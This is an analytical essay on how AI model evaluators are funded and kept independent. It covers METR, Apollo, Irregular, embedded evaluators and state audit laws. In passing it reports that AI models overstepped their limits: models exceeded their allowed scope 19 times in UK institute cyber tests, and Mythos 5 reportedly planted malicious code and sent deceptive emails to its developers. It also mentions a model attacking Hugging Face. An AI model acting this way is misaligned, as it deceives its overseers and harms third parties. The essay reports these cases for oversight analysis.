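An outside tester can catch problems that a developer misses, but developers that hire the same tester all share its blind spots. In this case, one firm's mistake put models from four companies on the open internet. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the incidents, which had looked like four companies losing control of their models, were largely one problem at one supplier. If so, developers need to manage their suppliers better. Anthropic's later analysis suggests that the models also need to behave better.

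A scoring error shared across all four developers' tests could be harder to find than an internet connection left open by mistake, which is visible once somebody looks. If Irregular's tests made every model look slightly worse at hacking than it was, comparing the four developers' results wouldn't reveal the error, because all the results would be wrong in the same direction. There is no evidence that this has happened.

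Sharing a supplier also had an advantage. Once Anthropic had found the fault, Irregular could warn OpenAI within two days and correct the tests for everyone. If each developer had built its own network and made its own mistake, each would have had to find the mistake on its own.

### What the public learned, client by client

| Developer | Known breaches | Public learned | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
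| Anthropic | Four incidents, starting in January | 30 July; the fourth in September | Anthropic's own search |
| OpenAI | One incident, date not given | 4 August | Notice from Irregular |
| Meta | One incident, date not given | 5 August | A report in The Information |
| Google | Three incidents, in May | 18 September | A report in The Wall Street Journal |

Google's announcement came fifty days after the first. Until then, nobody outside the companies could tell how far the problem had spread, and the gradual disclosure confused even careful reporters. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, a Reuters report, traced the breaches at Meta and Anthropic to configuration errors but said OpenAI's involved a model exploiting an unknown vulnerability. That was the attack on Hugging Face, which was separate from the Irregular incident OpenAI had disclosed the day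 before.

Only Irregular could have given the full picture at once. It said it didn't because its investigation was still under way and it wanted to respect its customers' own processes. Neither Irregular nor the journalists who covered the case attributed its silence to its contracts, but it is reasonable to infer that they played a part. Under terms like the ones OpenAI has published for its suppliers, a client's accident would almost certainly count as confidential, and Irregular would have needed Google's consent to name Google. But nobody outside knows what Irregular signed. It could also have kept silent out of courtesy to a valuable customer, or on a lawyer's advice, since breaking into a computer system can be a crime even when a model does it.

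Irregular might have been able to say in August, without giving names, that the fault had affected four clients and that one had not yet spoken publicly. Because its website already listed Google, this would have come close to identifying Google, but the public would not have believed for six weeks that the list of affected clients was complete.

### Whether payment had anything to do with it

Nothing shows that payment caused the fault. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic had hired Irregular to help test its models, but leaving the tests connected to the internet helped neither company. It led to a suspension of Anthropic's cyber tests and a summer of bad publicity for Irregular. The incentive to please a client explains a softened finding much better than it explains a misconfigured network.

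Lahav named haste as one of the causes of the incidents, and it is the one most closely linked to the client. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. The developer usually decides when a model launches, so its schedule may have left Irregular too little time to check the setup. Lahav didn't accuse his clients of this, and unpaid evaluators work to developers' deadlines too.

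The UK AI Security Institute, which developers don't pay, had similar trouble that summer. On 25 July it began a set of cyber tests in which models had internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It had told the models which systems they could attack, but not what they could do online. Models went beyond the limits 19 times. OpenAI disclosed that two of the cases involved its GPT-5.6 Sol. The others involved a model from another developer. Martin reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to its developers. The institute said its investigation found no harm.

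The institute handled the aftermath differently. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the tests began, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour. About a week later it published an account, naming the models, giving the number of incidents and their detection times, and promising an independent review. Irregular never published a comparable count. Having no paying clients to protect may have made openness easier for the institute, but it is also a public body that answers to a government, and it had caught the problem itself. One case of each kind is too few to tell which of these differences mattered most.

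## Evaluators that refuse developers' money and those that charge under rules

METR and Apollo Research test many of the same models, but METR refuses developers' money and Apollo generally charges a fee. METR believes independent funding helps keep its research accurate. Apollo wants evaluation to become an established industry in which testers make a living from their work, under rules that stop the fee from affecting the result.

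### METR's rules on money

METR accepts no compensation for assessing the risks of frontier models, according to its *Featured Research*, and says it has not taken funding from AI companies for anything else. Donations provide most of its funding. Its first large institutional supporter was the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put METR's share of the funding at about $17 million. Other donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's.

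METR also takes some government money. The UK AI Security Institute funds it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose AI models. METR advises the office on how to assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

Donors have recently become much more generous. In August 2026 METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Investors put comparable amounts into the commercial firms Gray Swan ($40 million) and Irregular ($80 million) in single rounds. Because METR's figure counts commitments, it may not receive all of the money for some time. METR's about page names its donors without giving amounts, so readers can't tell whether METR depends heavily on any one of them.

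METR's rule on individual donors has become stricter. In an undated fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR said it was open to gifts from developers' employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. According to its *Why donate?*, METR now can't accept donations made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction. The change makes sense because many of these employees presumably own shares in a company METR might criticise.

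The new rule still has gaps. METR's wording doesn't mention former employees, who may have kept their shares. An employee could also give to a pooled fund without asking for the money to go to METR, and the fund's managers could then pass some of it on. Both routes are much less direct than a fee, and there is no sign that anyone has used them to influence METR.

For conflicts of interest in general, METR promises to reduce them where it can and to disclose any that remain in the report concerned.

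### What METR still needs from developers

Developers give METR free model access and what it calls "significant free tokens". METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that cut them off would make much of its other work more expensive too. METR could probably afford to buy tokens for public models out of its donations, but it couldn't buy access to unreleased models, because developers don't sell it.

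METR labels each of its risk assessments either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Of the 22 on its list, 19 are partnerships, including every assessment of an American company's model. The other three cover publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

In its report on four developers' internal AI agents, METR said that it relies on strong working relationships with the companies. It therefore set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. Such a comparison would have been very useful to a bank choosing between Google's and Anthropic's models. METR stands by its conclusions, but it left out some detail to keep the developers involved, even though none of them was paying it.

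Confidentiality also limits what METR's staff can say. METR tells them to base any comment about a developer on public information alone. They may report that one company's model did better than another's in METR's tests. Outside official statements, they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no developer has anything close to a particular ability. They should also avoid confirming that METR lacks access to a model, because people could infer from a series of denials which models it can access.

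These rules protect real secrets, and paid firms presumably have similar rules. But a METR researcher who learned privately that a developer was careless couldn't say so in an interview, just as an employee of a paid firm couldn't.

METR has another, non-financial conflict of interest. It helped to propose frontier safety policies, in which developers set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous, and it has advised developers on them. It now reviews the risk reports that Anthropic publishes under its own policy. METR has criticised some of those reports, but if the whole approach turned out to be a mistake, it would have to criticise an idea it helped to propose. American law bars auditors from keeping the books of the companies they audit for much the same reason.

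METR also competes with developers for staff. It needs people who understand how the newest models are trained and made safe, most of whom could work for a developer. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies. In its fundraising appeal, METR said that the main limit on its work was finding excellent new researchers and engineers, and that fundraising partly limited its hiring. Developers therefore affect METR's budget without giving it money, because when they raise salaries, METR needs more from its donors.

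Many people have also moved between evaluators and developers. METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. The Argentine news site El Destape describes this history in *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* and reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

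A tester who hopes to work for a developer, or has friends there, might write a gentler report about it. Refusing fees does nothing to prevent this, whether the tester works at a nonprofit or a company. But a former employee may know a developer's weak points and which reassurances to doubt.

### Apollo's rules for charging

Apollo Research set out its policy in November 2025. It generally asks the organisations it works for to pay fair market value, at least until the field develops something better. The post lists four rules:

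1. Apollo doesn't accept work if the pay depends on the outcome.
2. It doesn't take other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
3. Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation stays out of Apollo's evaluation of it.
4. Apollo doesn't accept work that would misrepresent its research or results.

The first rule matches OpenAI's promise to its outside testers, and both leave a developer free to hire a different tester next time. The second rule is stricter, because it would prevent a developer from buying a large stake in Apollo and remaining a client, as Meta did with Scale AI. The third would keep an Apollo researcher who owned OpenAI shares away from OpenAI's models.

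Apollo's second rule may be stricter than METR's policy on free tokens. If a developer gave Apollo tokens for research unrelated to an evaluation, the gift would look a lot like a miscellaneous grant. METR openly takes tokens for such work. Apollo's post doesn't mention tokens, though, so Apollo may see them differently.

Apollo Research wrote these rules while it was still part of a nonprofit. Two months later it announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, an organisation that gives a project a legal home, to become a public benefit corporation. It hired an outside firm to value its intellectual property, then bought the property from the nonprofit at that valuation. Donors had helped pay for the research, so a low price would have passed some of their gift to the new company's investors.

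The venture capital firm 50Y led Apollo's first investment round, which included about ten other investors. Apollo's rule on financial interests covers the individuals who might work on an evaluation. Apollo has not published a rule for cases where one of its investors also owns part of a developer it tests.

To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first person to hold the seat is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of rapid AI progress. If the board grows to six, Apollo will reserve a second seat in the same way. The reserved seats would hold a third of the votes at either size, so the other directors could outvote them unless the reserved seats carry a veto, which Apollo doesn't mention.

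Apollo is also building products, starting with tools to monitor and control AI agents that write code. It wants to sell them first to companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents, which could include the developers it evaluates. Its second rule covers grants and investments but not product sales. A developer could in principle spend much more on Apollo's monitoring tools than on its tests, which would give Apollo more to lose from a harsh report. Apollo keeps the product team separate from its research, and no public evidence shows that a developer it tests has bought the product.

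### Evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

By autumn 2026 both kinds of evaluator were arguing for deeper access. Apollo Research argues in *Our blog* that testing a finished model couldn't have caught a problem like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo says evaluators would need to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

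On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire for a first round of such work, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for evidence on whether OpenAI's training could have encouraged models to work against their developers, whether models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI would notice.

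Apollo is well qualified to judge that last question, but it has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells monitoring, so a report that OpenAI's monitoring had missed something would be good publicity. Gray Swan has a similar conflict because it tests models and sells a filter to protect them.

Apollo's publication terms are much better than those OpenAI has published for its suppliers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions and what readers can check for themselves. Apollo's norms suggest it would normally charge for this kind of work, so an evaluator probably doesn't have to give up its fee to get the right to publish criticism.

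The terms are stricter about what Apollo learns from conversations. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, such as from logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The restriction guards against publishing gossip, but it also gives OpenAI a way to keep a true and embarrassing fact out of the report.

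Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. That autumn OpenAI fired three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said that working closely with independent safety groups remained central to its safety work. If employees fear for their jobs, METR will have as much trouble learning from them as Apollo will.

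Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose four credible groups. He also thinks the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access that employees have, because OpenAI offers them only some of the resources its own researchers use. This shortfall affects all four groups, whether or not OpenAI pays them.

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will fund that work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. It is also discussing trial projects with nonprofits that the nonprofits would fund themselves. In October, METR placed a team of six inside Anthropic with employee-level access.

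Accenture has more at stake with Anthropic than an evaluation fee. The two companies have run a joint business group since a partnership was announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture would seem not to meet. Apollo's published rules wouldn't clearly rule out a similar arrangement, since they cover a developer's grants and investments but not a joint business.

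### How the evaluators compare

Other nonprofits take developers' money in limited ways. FAR.AI does some paid consulting for developers, and some of its grant money may also come from them indirectly. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the AI Safety Fund among its main supporters, and the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, supports that fund. A grant from a shared fund is safer than a fee, however, because a single developer that disliked a finding couldn't easily withdraw the grant.

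Epoch AI sells its services to companies. It once signed a contract with OpenAI that kept OpenAI's funding secret, and it now promises to disclose industry sponsorship. The table compares these arrangements with those of METR, Apollo, Accenture and SecureBio, the nonprofit that tested GPT-5.6 for biological risks.

| Evaluator | Legal form | Money from developers | In-kind support | Developer's influence on publication |
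|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | None | Model access and free tokens | OpenAI had to approve its GPT-5.6 Sol report; no company could veto the four-company report |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Fees at market rates, but no other grants or investments | Access and computing power for its work inside OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
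| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | Some consulting fees, and a grant from an industry-backed fund | Unclear | Has turned down contracts that restricted publication |
| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | Paid partnerships | Unclear | Unclear; promises to disclose sponsorship |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Not disclosed for GPT-5.6 | Early versions of GPT-5.6 without biological filters | Unclear |
| Accenture | Company | Direct payment from Anthropic | Access similar to an employee's | Unclear |

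A nonprofit can take fees, and nonprofit status doesn't determine who controls its reports. METR takes the least money but needed OpenAI's approval for a report in June 2026. Five months later, Apollo agreed terms that rule out redactions made only to hide bad news. OpenAI's embarrassing summer in between may explain the difference.

### Whether donations can pay for enough testing

Apollo's main argument for becoming a company was that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its tests. By August 2026 METR, a testing nonprofit, had raised far more money than many people would have expected, which weakens the argument.

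But thorough testing inside developers would use up even METR's money quickly. Suppose a researcher costs $1 million a year in salary and overheads, a figure invented for illustration. A team of six at each of the six companies that signed the White House document would cost $36 million a year, so METR's $71 million would last about two years and leave nothing for its other research.

Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed METR's access to Anthropic but said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expected METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. If he is right, evaluators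 will need several times as many people, and donors may not want to pay for them indefinitely when the companies under examination could easily afford to.

Fees solve this problem because income grows with the amount of testing, but they also make the evaluator dependent on its clients. A firm that hires 50 people to serve two developers has to find other work for many of them if one developer leaves, so it may be more cautious about offending either than it was when it had ten employees. An evaluator funded by donations could face a similar risk if it grew quickly on a few large gifts. Its donors would have less reason than developers to object to a harsh report, but they might move on to another cause.

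Some donors also have aims of their own, and the mapping study of system cards found that a small, recurring set of funders supports the outside evaluators. METR and FAR.AI both name Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among their supporters. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a major supporter of FAR.AI and gave Apollo a grant when Apollo was part of a nonprofit. A donor that several evaluators depend on could affect many reports at once, although nobody has shown that one has tried to.

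El Destape notes that some of METR's funders have ties to effective altruism. Many people in that movement worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, so these donors might welcome frightening results. But METR has often reached fairly mild conclusions. For example, it found that the risk of catastrophe from one Anthropic model was very low.

Donors' aims probably have more effect on which questions evaluators ask. METR studies whether people could lose control of AI, and the $71 million will pay for work on subjects such as autonomous capabilities and AI incidents. A donor who cared mainly about bad medical advice or unfair hiring decisions would fund different tests. Developers also steer research when they choose which tests to buy, but they mostly buy what they need to release a model.

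### Critics who think both kinds serve developers

An adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, argues that METR, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute end up helping the companies they test. One of the three main points in *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI corporations* is that test results matter only if a law stops developers from releasing dangerous models, and that evaluators have drawn attention and money away from campaigns for such laws. The adviser knew of no case in which an outside evaluation had forced a company to block, delay or restrict a model.

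Apollo's advice against releasing a snapshot of Claude Opus 4 is the closest thing to a counterexample. But Anthropic's staff had already noticed the problem, and nobody could have forced Anthropic to follow the advice.

The adviser also thinks developers should have to prove that their work is safe before they continue, because many leading researchers have warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Outside testing reverses this burden of proof, because companies carry on unless someone shows that a particular model is dangerous. The AI Security Institute says its tests can't establish that a system is safe. A developer can still mention those tests in a system card, and some readers will take them as reassurance.

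The article's third point is that the evaluators aren't independent. Developers decide when an evaluator gets access and on what confidentiality terms. The adviser reports that unnamed insiders said they couldn't publicly criticise developers without losing access to their models. This is the article's most serious charge, but outsiders can't verify it without names or examples. METR's account of how relationships affected its four-company report gives the charge some support, though METR has also published criticism of Anthropic and kept its access.

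The adviser adds that charities and taxpayers pay for testing that developers get for free. This complaint applies to METR and the AI Security Institute but much less to Apollo, which charges developers. METR could address it by charging too, but would then have paying clients it could lose. If Apollo stopped charging, its donors would be covering costs for some of the richest companies in the industry.

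Several readers of the article disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that some laws exist, including the EU's AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, and believed that evaluators had helped pass them. Another argued that lawmakers can regulate more easily if capable evaluators already exist, because a law then only has to require developers to work with them. That approach depends on someone passing the law, and it gives evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with developers until then.

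The first commenter was also unimpressed by the complaint about staff moving between evaluators and developers. Financial regulators hire from Wall Street because they need people who understand it, and experts on frontier AI are even harder to find. The commenter thought fear of losing access was a much better criticism, since it describes a specific way a developer could influence what an evaluator says.

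A reader of METR's report on four developers commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was true of METR's first tests in 2023, when it had no right to warn outsiders. By early 2026, it could publish the report without the four developers' approval. METR didn't start charging developers in that time, so a change in payment can't explain the better terms.

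Developers probably made concessions partly because they had come to need evaluators' reputations. After the incidents of summer 2026, they had to persuade politicians and customers that outsiders were monitoring them. NPR still described the relationship as lopsided that autumn, since no uniform rules governed it. If public attention fades, developers could offer worse terms when the current agreements end. Neither METR's refusal of fees nor Apollo's rules for charging them would oblige a developer to give evaluators access.

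## Laws, standards and funding schemes meant to protect findings from the payer

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year and publish the auditor's report. The developers will still choose and pay their auditors. Two laws that California passed in 2026 also let companies pay their own assessors. Researchers and the AI developer Anthropic have proposed ways to reduce evaluators' dependence on the companies they assess, such as paying evaluators from a shared fund.

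### What the Illinois audit covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, defined as companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A yearly audit checks whether the developer has complied.

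The frontier AI laws in California and New York do not require an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must describe how they use outside assessors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that this leaves the developer to write its own commitment.

An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer complies with the law and with the developer's own framework, but doesn't have to test a model. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass easily. The audit could still make it harder to hide the results of a paid test, because the law requires a large developer releasing a model to summarise the results of the risk assessments made under its framework and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law also bars the developer from making materially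 false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

If a testing firm warned a developer that its model could cripple a power grid, but the system card reported only a milder result, the auditor could compare the card with the firm's original report, because it has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs. At present, usually only the developer and the firm can make that comparison.

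The auditor might still miss some tests, because a developer could commission one outside its framework and argue that it didn't have to report the results. The audit also provides little information about harms below the catastrophic threshold, such as a model leaking one customer's records to another, unless the developer's framework happens to cover them.

### Who chooses the evaluator

Under SB 315, a developer can't hire an auditor if either company has "a financial interest in the other party". That would presumably stop Scale AI from auditing Meta while Meta owns 49% of Scale. The law doesn't define a financial interest, so it is less clear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic, its partner in a joint business group. A court might also have to decide whether a large contract for training data counts as one.

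The auditor's report must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest and the firm's procedures for managing conflicts. It may therefore disclose some ties that the law allows, but it might not cover a founder or director who took no part in the audit.

The developer can change auditors every year without giving a reason. It could also interview several firms and hire the one whose methods seem least likely to cause trouble. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent such shopping around, along with compulsory disclosure of financial relationships. Illinois could easily add a rule like the one that requires American listed companies to announce a change of auditor and disclose certain disagreements with the old one.

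California's AB 1405 defines independence more broadly. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an AI auditor can't take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. The wording could cover a joint business or a large data contract. But the law specifies that reasonable pay for the audit isn't, on its own, a prohibited interest.

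AB 1405 also bars auditors from assessing a system or control that they materially designed, built or operated for the client. A firm like Gray Swan therefore couldn't audit safeguards it had built for the developer around its own filter, and Irregular's help with training clients' models could disqualify it from some audits. The Illinois law has no similar rule.

People who have recently worked for the client on the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law only bans them from seeking one during the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions.

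California's other law, SB 813, creates a class of approved assessors called independent verification organisations. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the state's Government Operations Agency to consider whether an applicant has "no operational or management dependence on the party being assessed" and reaches its conclusions free of that party's control. The law doesn't oblige anyone to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls it a voluntary framework.

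The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires tests of the models themselves, whereas an auditor under the Illinois law might never run one. Charnock and colleagues quote the Code's rule that developers who sign must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", though Koivula and Tlaie note that it requires independent assessments only in certain situations. The developer still has to find the evaluator, which gives it a large say in who is chosen.

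The White House accord of September 2026 offers weaker protection because it is voluntary. A company that hired a lenient auditor, or later stopped using auditors, would face bad publicity at most.

A stricter arrangement would have a regulator assign evaluators by lottery, as researchers did with the pollution auditors in Gujarat. None of the Illinois and California laws does this. Suppose four firms are qualified to audit frontier developers, and one is lenient. A developer that chooses its own auditor can hire the lenient firm every year. If a regulator draws a firm at random each year, the developer has a 25% chance of getting the lenient one in any given year and a less than 2% chance of getting it three years in a row (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25).

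Under a lottery, a firm also wouldn't lose its next assignment for reporting honestly. In the invented example of a firm that risked $1.8 million in future fees by being harsh, that expected loss would fall to zero. A harsh report could still cost the firm money if it also sold the developer a filter or training data, so a lottery would work best alongside a ban on other business with the developers in the draw.

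Developers would have reasonable objections. A firm that is good at finding universal jailbreaks may be poor at building realistic networks, so the regulator would need separate pools for different skills, and some might contain only one or two firms. More outsiders would also learn each developer's secrets. With four firms and a new draw each year, an average of 2.3 different firms would learn them over three years, compared with one if the developer kept the same firm. A lottery also wouldn't prevent lazy work. Rechecking a fifth of AI audits, as the Gujarat trial did with readings, would add about 20% to the cost if each recheck took as much work as the original audit.

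### Who pays

Illinois lets a developer pay its auditor as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the results. SB 813 has the same rule and lets verification organisations charge the company they assess "reasonable market rates". OpenAI makes a similar promise to its outside testers. In all three cases, the developer can still hire someone else the next year.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common assessment fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, when they wrote, the top companies were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion a year, so each would have owed roughly $10 million to $50 million. They consider this similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Even $10 million would cover an embedded team of six at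 the $1 million per researcher assumed earlier.

The formula could miss some developers. A company that builds data centres has high capital spending, while one that rents computers from a cloud provider records much of the same cost as an operating expense, so two developers training similar models might owe very different amounts. A charge based on the computing power used for training would avoid this, but the fund would have to know how much each company used, which many developers keep secret.

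An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. They think independent management would also help with the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool resources.

A fund of this kind would greatly reduce the power of any one developer. The developers as a group would keep some influence, because they could all stop contributing. An evaluator might therefore hesitate to publish a finding that every developer disliked, such as that a safeguard they all relied on didn't work.

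Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating assessors away from a company after a set period, a protected channel for reporting interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate, but they don't specify who would impose the sanctions. The fund also couldn't test an unreleased model unless the developer handed it over, so a company could pay its share and still give assessors only three days of access to the wrong version.

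The historical model for the proposed AI fund is the German inspection association TÜV. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a brewery, killing one person, and more than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Insurance gave the association a reason to be accurate, because it could lose money if it passed a dangerous boiler. The AI fund wouldn't have that incentive, since it wouldn't pay for the damage if an assessor missed a serious flaw.

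Insurers could help by charging less to developers that pass a credible test, which would give developers a reason to hire an evaluator the insurer trusts rather than the most lenient one. Koivula and Tlaie admit that this would be difficult. A boiler explosion damages one brewery, but a flaw in a widely used model could lead to claims all over the world at once, and insurers may not want to cover that at any price.

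Anthropic has endorsed a similar change in how evaluators are paid. In a June 2026 policy framework, the company called for government or pooled funding so that evaluators can stay financially independent of any one developer. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the framework.

Government funding would remove the developers' influence over the budget, but taxpayers would bear the cost, and a new government could cut the funding. A mandatory levy on developers would be harder for them to withdraw than a voluntary contribution, but it would require legislation and a public body to collect and distribute the money.

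### Who may publish the findings

Illinois's SB 315 gives a developer 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a summary and a copy of the report. The developer may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law, so it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. OpenAI's published supplier terms set no deadline and let the company refuse publication.

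However, the developer does the redacting, and it can bind the auditor to confidentiality, require work to be done on its premises, and limit note-taking and copying. If the developer removed the examples that showed how serious a failure was, the auditor might not be free to tell readers that the remaining text was misleading. Even the state's attorney general and emergency management agency have a right only to a redacted report. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model plus five years, so a court might eventually see it.

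California's laws do much less to inform the public. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and nobody has to publish it. The report must state what the auditor didn't assess and describe any "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access" available to it. Most published AI evaluations have lacked that information, but under the bill only the client is sure to get it. SB 813 requires approved verification organisations to report to the state each year on their methods and on funding changes that could affect their independence, but not on their findings.

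Anthropic's framework would give evaluators more freedom than any of these laws. An evaluator would see a developer's full risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models, and publish a review. The review would cover whether the developer's redactions were appropriate and whether the evaluator disagreed with any of the main claims. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information such as a model's design, but could otherwise generally publish what they liked, including complaints about the developer's behavior during the review.

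The last point would help with obstruction, because an evaluator could tell the public that a developer had ignored its questions for a month. Anthropic's rules would still let a developer choose its evaluator, as long as the evaluator was qualified and had no financial interest or major conflicts. Developers would face embarrassment and lose some secrecy, since readers can learn something about a model even from a review that omits its technical details.

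### What embedded evaluators would add

Even an evaluator that is free to publish everything can report only what it has seen. Embedded assessments, which Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to host, are meant to let evaluators see more. Charnock and colleagues, who recommend terms for these assessments, report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have also signalled general support for the idea.

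They want evaluators to start with three subjects: how well a developer monitors its internal AI agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended throughout training and use. For example, if the developer uses a program to flag suspicious behaviour by its agents, an embedded evaluator could find out whether anyone reads the flags.

The assessments would run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The developer could make narrow redactions for sensitive information, and the evaluator would tell readers if a redaction mattered to the conclusions. The developer would publish a plan for dealing with the recommendations, and a senior employee would be responsible for the company's response. Serious unresolved problems would go to an oversight body within the company.

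Charnock and colleagues give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee as an example of what that body could be. Its chair, Zico Kolter, co-founded Gray Swan, which might compete with the evaluator making the complaint. Charnock and colleagues also want particularly serious concerns to reach a government body if the company's own arrangements fail, which would bypass any such conflict.

An evaluator who works alongside a company's safety team for a year may come to see the company's problems the way the team does. Koivula and Tlaie recommend rotation because a long partnership can also make an assessor dependent on the company. Continuous assessment and rotation are compatible if an evaluator keeps a permanent team at the developer but regularly replaces its members. The developer would then have to explain its systems to newcomers more often, and the team would lose some of the knowledge that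 makes continuous assessment useful.

Some embedded evaluators are paid by the developer and others aren't. Anthropic is funding Accenture's team, while METR accepts no fee. In the United States, inspectors who work inside slaughterhouses and banks are government officials, and the business can't send them away if it dislikes a finding. An embedded AI evaluator needs the developer's agreement, and a hostile developer could decline to renew it.

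Developers also worry about leaks, because evaluators working in a developer's office see and overhear things unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take off-site and making them wait before joining a competitor. But supervision could discourage employees from speaking frankly, since an engineer is less likely to mention a broken alarm if someone from the company is standing beside the evaluator.

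### Who checks the evaluator

AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit in California without registering, and anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. Auditors must keep the evidence behind their conclusions for at least ten years. The state can remove an auditor from the register after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem, and can refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors can't punish or silence employees who report violations.

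The law covers only audits of the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. Most of what Gray Swan and Irregular sell to developers probably falls outside it, because attacking a model is different from checking whether a company follows its procedures. A firm could soften a private red-teaming report without breaking the law's independence rules.

Licensed accountants can meet the law's independence requirements by following their profession's rules, which are stricter and better tested than any in AI evaluation. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. But an accountant can follow every rule and still miss a weakness that an experienced attacker would notice.

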